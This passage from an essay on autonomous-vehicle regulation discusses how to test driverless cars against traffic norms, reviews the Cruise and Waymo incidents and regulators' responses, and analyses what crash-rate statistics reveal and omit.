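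Their last argument is that the road can produce an unlimited number of situations, so training and test data will always lack some of the rare ones. This argument doesn't depend on the nature of ethics, but in ethics the rare situations may be the most dangerous.

These arguments don't quite establish that a moral benchmark is impossible. The dispute about moral truth means that researchers can't take correct answers for granted, but it doesn't show that there are none. The argument from rare situations would also rule out benchmarks for detecting pedestrians, which engineers use as evidence rather than proof because they are incomplete. The argument about agreement is much stronger. A car that perfectly matched the Moral Machine's averages would favour the rich, and calling its score "ethical" would hide that.

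A tester can avoid the problem by judging only whether a system follows the norm, not whether the norm is right. A driving examiner can tell whether a learner is breaking a 50 km/h speed limit without knowing why the limit is 50. Similarly, once a legislature has banned weighting by personal characteristics, an examiner can run the same simulated emergency twice, changing only the pedestrian's sex, and see whether the car's path changes. The result shows whether the car obeys the ban, and even people who think the ban is wrong can accept it. LaCroix and Luccioni could probably accept it too, since they want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics and to state whose values they mean.

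The disagreement returns when the norm is vague. Suppose the examiner changes the pedestrian's age from 30 to 80, and the car steers further away. The car passes only if the EU's ban is read loosely, so that age is allowed in injury estimates. The examiner has to choose a reading to mark the test, and would then be setting part of the norm.

### Police officers, ambulances and roadworks

Norms are often vaguest about exceptional situations, and tests cover these situations less thoroughly too. Regulation 157's road tests must check that the car keeps to the speed limit and responds to a lorry in front. Tests involving roadworks, closed lanes and approaching emergency vehicles are only "recommended". If the authority sees a reason to, it may ask whether the car can cope with someone directing traffic or a driver coming the wrong way, and it can accept documents instead of a test.

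This is easier to defend for a motorway system that can hand control back to a person than for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Driverless cars have already made mistakes around emergency crews. In the United States, GlobalAutoRegs lists emergency responders and work zones among the planned chapters of the federal guidance, which will be voluntary. Consumer Reports found that 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars and another 20% somewhat supported it. Such a test would show whether a car can detect a police officer, but not whether it follows the officer's directions.

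A proper test would have to cover both cases where the norm applies and cases that only look similar. For example, a car should normally obey an officer who waves it through a red light, including at night, in the rain and when the officer is holding a torch. But it should stay put when the person waving is hailing a taxi or greeting a friend, even if that person is wearing a yellow jacket. An examiner who tested only real signals would pass a car that obeys anyone who waves.

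It is harder to test how a car responds to an ambulance coming up behind it. The car may have to cross a solid line to let the ambulance through, but the recommended checks in the same road tests include making sure it doesn't cross solid lines where lane changes are prohibited. Unless lawmakers have written down the exception, one examiner could pass a manoeuvre that another would fail. Examiners would also need to know how long the car may take to move and whether it may mount an empty pavement.

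Once the exception is clear, collecting enough evidence is manageable. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails fewer than one time in 100, an examiner needs 299 successes in a row. The examiner can run that many trials quickly in a simulator, and could run them in a few days on a track with an actor in police uniform. The examiner should keep the exact scenes secret, because a manufacturer that knew all 299 could train its car to pass them without teaching it to recognise a police officer in other scenes.

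## Learning from incidents and changing the norm

A car that mishandles one police signal in 200 has about a 22% chance of passing all 299 of the examiner's trials. Waymo's robotaxis give more than half a million rides a week, so a fault like that soon occurs on the street. Somebody then has to notice it, find out what happened, and change the software or the norm behind it.

| Step | Who controls it in the United States | Where it tends to stall |
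|---|---|---|
| Recording | the company, which holds the car's sensor data | outsiders see what the company shows them |
| Reporting | the company, under federal and state orders | events without a crash mostly don't count |
| Investigation | federal and state agencies, and firms the company hires | it can take years |
| Public reaction | riders, bystanders and journalists | somebody has to be filming |
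| Software change | the company, sometimes through a recall | the fix may not work |
| New regulation | NHTSA, state agencies and legislatures | nobody has to write one |

The company whose car is under suspicion controls much of the path from an incident to a changed norm. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was running within 30 seconds of the impact, but they generally don't have to report a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything. The EU's duty, called in-service reporting, is broader. It requires manufacturers to report how their systems perform in use, including some events without a crash, such as a car's failure to reach a safe stop when it needed to.

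Investigators are more independent, but slow. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, studies crashes and recommends changes but can't impose them. In March 2026, it reported on two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which cars using hands-free partial automation hit stationary vehicles. In a letter to NHTSA that April, two years after the crashes, the NTSB (2026) listed insufficient federal oversight among the safety problems. NHTSA still had to decide whether to act.

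### Pulling over with someone underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, ran her over and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the car had failed to locate the woman and had misjudged both its own position and which part of it had hit her.

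Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, but not after running somebody over, because the car could drag them. If dragging somebody is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, a car that can't be sure which has happened should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000.

Under the UN's draft rule, a car should normally stay where it is after a collision, which avoids this calculation. The rule also covers side collisions, so it would have kept the Cruise car still even though the car misclassified the impact as one. This is a good argument for the rule, even though it is crude and will sometimes delay an ambulance.

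Cruise quickly changed its software, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 so that they would stay put after a similar crash. It estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 270 million miles would have between 3 and 27 such crashes.

Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the crash in meetings with regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that connection problems kept some of them from seeing the car pull over, and that Cruise's staff didn't mention it. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise acknowledged that its failure to disclose the dragging was part of the DMV's reason. The chief executive resigned, and the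 company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators. The firm criticised the company but said the evidence so far didn't establish that anyone had set out to mislead officials. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

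The crash put two norms in dispute, one about moving a car after a collision and the other about telling regulators the truth. Breaking the second did at least as much damage to Cruise. A regulator that can't trust a company's account of one crash has little reason to trust its safety case.

### Seventeen miles an hour outside a school

On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked hard before the impact, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

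Waymo's claim is plausible, since a computer reacts faster than a person. But NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street outside a school at that hour. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this, because it covers only how well each driver reacts. Its imaginary driver presumably meets the child at the same 17 mph, regardless of how fast a good driver would have been going.

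Small differences in speed matter a lot here. Suppose the robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph, took 0.2 seconds to respond, then braked at 8 m/s² and hit the child at 6 mph. Had it been travelling at 16 mph, it would have stopped just in time. On the same assumptions, the human driver in Waymo's model, who responds more slowly, would have stopped in time from a little under 13 mph. A careful driver passing double-parked cars outside a school might well have been driving at 12 mph, and would then have done better than the robotaxi.

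The dispute is therefore over Kuipers's norm about slowing down before anybody steps out. Two federal agencies, NHTSA and the NTSB, opened investigations, but no new rule immediately followed. Even if they find that the car should have been going slower, someone would still have to decide how much slower, and near which schools.

### Three cars in one closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow down all the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that footage showed an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

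California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people were present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the work-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

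Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. SFist (2026) quotes a Bay Area rider who wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" on a closed road. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway work zones, according to ABC7 News. It updated the software and began returning to freeways on 29 July, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports. Just over three months later, its cars again entered a closed road.

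Waymo and the DMV agree that cars should stay out of closed lanes, but they disagree about how much a breach matters when nobody is hurt and the company's overall record is good. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept about three cars in one closure. The cars run the same software, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the next, while human drivers who ignore the cones are more likely to have separate reasons.

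The order also shifted the burden of proof to Waymo. Before freeway rides resume, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will judge that evidence itself and has given no timeline. Because it controls the permits, the DMV was able to act within six days, and it is the only body in this case that has, without Waymo's agreement, changed what the cars may do.

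### Getting out of the way

The DMV's interest in emergency vehicles followed a federal warning. In a letter dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

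The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The distinction matters because developers can put off fixing an edge case, but a car that lacks a basic ability arguably shouldn't be on the road yet. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that crews arriving at an emergency don't bring extra people to drive a robotaxi away, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

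The letter asked for meetings by the end of July. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that it specified no penalties, although the agency said it would keep using its enforcement powers. Morrison wants federal standards for driverless cars' behavior in place before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so for now much depends on how the companies respond to the letter.

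### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's best defence is its crash record. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The reduction was 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians.

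The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached similar results by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even with the doubtful cases included.

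This filter was necessary because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
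|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

These figures are impressive, and it is reassuring that a different method found almost the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo's own. But the total reveals little about how the risk is shared. Waymo's rate for crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, based on only three crashes. The true rate could be from 62% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high, so this study can't show whether cyclists are better off.

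The absence of deaths also proves little. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same 50 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

Part of the fall in injuries is unrelated to how well the cars drive, because the robotaxi was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes and there were fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues accept that this may be a real benefit, but they warn that empty cars could cancel it out by adding traffic. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

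Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human average far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison with human drivers legitimate, but say that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a car safe. A lower crash rate also can't show that the car drives like the competent and careful driver in the UN draft.

Crash rates are least useful for the faults that worried regulators in 2026. Teoh and colleagues left out freeways, because Waymo didn't carry passengers on them until November 2025. A car that enters a work zone and hits no one adds miles but no crash, so it slightly lowers the crash rate. If a robotaxi holds up an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't appear in any crash table.

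Frightened passengers don't appear either. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading psychological harm much as engineers grade physical hazards, by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily someone can control it. A brief rise in heart rate would rank low and lasting anxiety high. Engineers could have graded the experience of the rider whose car sped past the construction trucks this way, although its severity is much harder to measure than damage to a bumper.

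Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use. An update can fix or introduce a fault across the fleet in days.

The averages still matter. If Waymo's cars are as safe on freeways as on streets whenever the road is open, the ban may put some passengers into cars with worse drivers. The DMV prioritized protecting a few road workers from a visible danger over a possible benefit to many unidentifiable travellers. That seems right while the fault remained unfixed, but someone who considers only total harm could reasonably disagree.

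### Safer than whom?

Many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan published three studies of 4,566 people that examined why. They found that people tend to distrust algorithms and to believe they drive better than average. Someone who believes this would not expect to be safer in a car that only matches the average driver. The researchers worried that demanding so much safety would delay cars that could save lives.

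Some of these demands make sense, though. Because a minority of bad drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people probably do have fewer crashes than average. People outside the car never chose its risks, and a single fault can affect a whole fleet. Reimer thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

After a crash, people are sometimes more lenient with a machine than with a person. In 2020, Edmond Awad and a team that included other Moral Machine researchers described to participants crashes in which a person and a car shared control and a pedestrian died. When only the person or only the machine had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that had. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the person. Awad's team concluded that juries might be too lenient with faulty software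 and that legislators should set the standards instead. Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not the company, which fits this pattern.

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites research in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for an autonomous vehicle's crash than for a human driver's. But the paper's own survey suggests that professionals may blame themselves. It asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine a self-driving ambulance whose crew don't have to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on an ordinary journey, 21 chose the crew, 8 the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 the fire department.

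On an emergency run, participants trusted the ambulance less and felt more anxious about it, but 30 of the 34 still named the same party. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned the crew about 85% of the responsibility. One participant said they would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible.

The sample is tiny, only one participant had ever ridden in a robotaxi, and everyone answered about ordinary driving first, which may have led some to repeat their answer. Still, a crew that has always taken responsibility for its driving would plausibly keep doing so. If it treats a crash as its own failure, the fire department may order more training and leave the software uncorrected.

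### Whose complaints count

Anyone can send NHTSA a complaint about a vehicle. In California, a law in force since July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. But complaints with a video seem to attract the most attention. The rider's post in May preceded the first freeway pause, although Waymo cited no particular incident, and the clip of the traffic break was circulating before the DMV's order became public. According to Potter, Waymo says it "took public feedback seriously" while working on its fixes. Riders are well placed to give this kind of feedback because they are seated, have a phone and are paying customers, unlike a road worker who jumps clear of a robotaxi at night.

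Commenting formally on draft rules takes more time and knowledge. The California DMV's *DMV Latest News* lists a 15-day comment period on driverless vehicles that opened in January 2026. When NHTSA asked for comments on its crash-reporting order this spring, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied for the carmakers whose crashes the order covers. Carmakers are entitled to comment, and they know things about reporting that regulators need to hear. But a nine-year-old pedestrian won't submit a comment, and a parent in Santa Monica would first have to learn that docket NHTSA-2026-0529 existed.

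Politicians can speak for people who don't comment. In March 2026, US Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the remote workers who guide driverless cars out of difficult situations, after finding that companies' standards for these workers varied widely. Few pedestrians know these workers exist, so few could have complained about them. A citizens' assembly could also question the companies, if it included road workers and cyclists.

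First responders' complaints seem to have received the most attention. First responders belong to large public organisations, they have radio logs and supervisors, and people notice when a fire engine is blocked. Even so, NHTSA sent its letter only after "multiple instances", and it could only ask the companies for solutions.

In-service reporting doesn't require a complaint, but it usually starts with something the car detected or the company noticed. If a pedestrian leaps back from a car that never detected them, the car's log could show an uneventful drive. The reports are therefore most likely to omit the people whom the sensors miss.

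Teoh and colleagues want companies to report monthly mileage for each location, describe damage in standard terms, and stop blacking out entire accounts of crashes. Those changes would make crash rates quicker to calculate and harder to dispute. A regulator could also look for close calls by requiring companies to keep recordings from work zones, school streets and emergency scenes, and letting outside inspectors choose which to watch.
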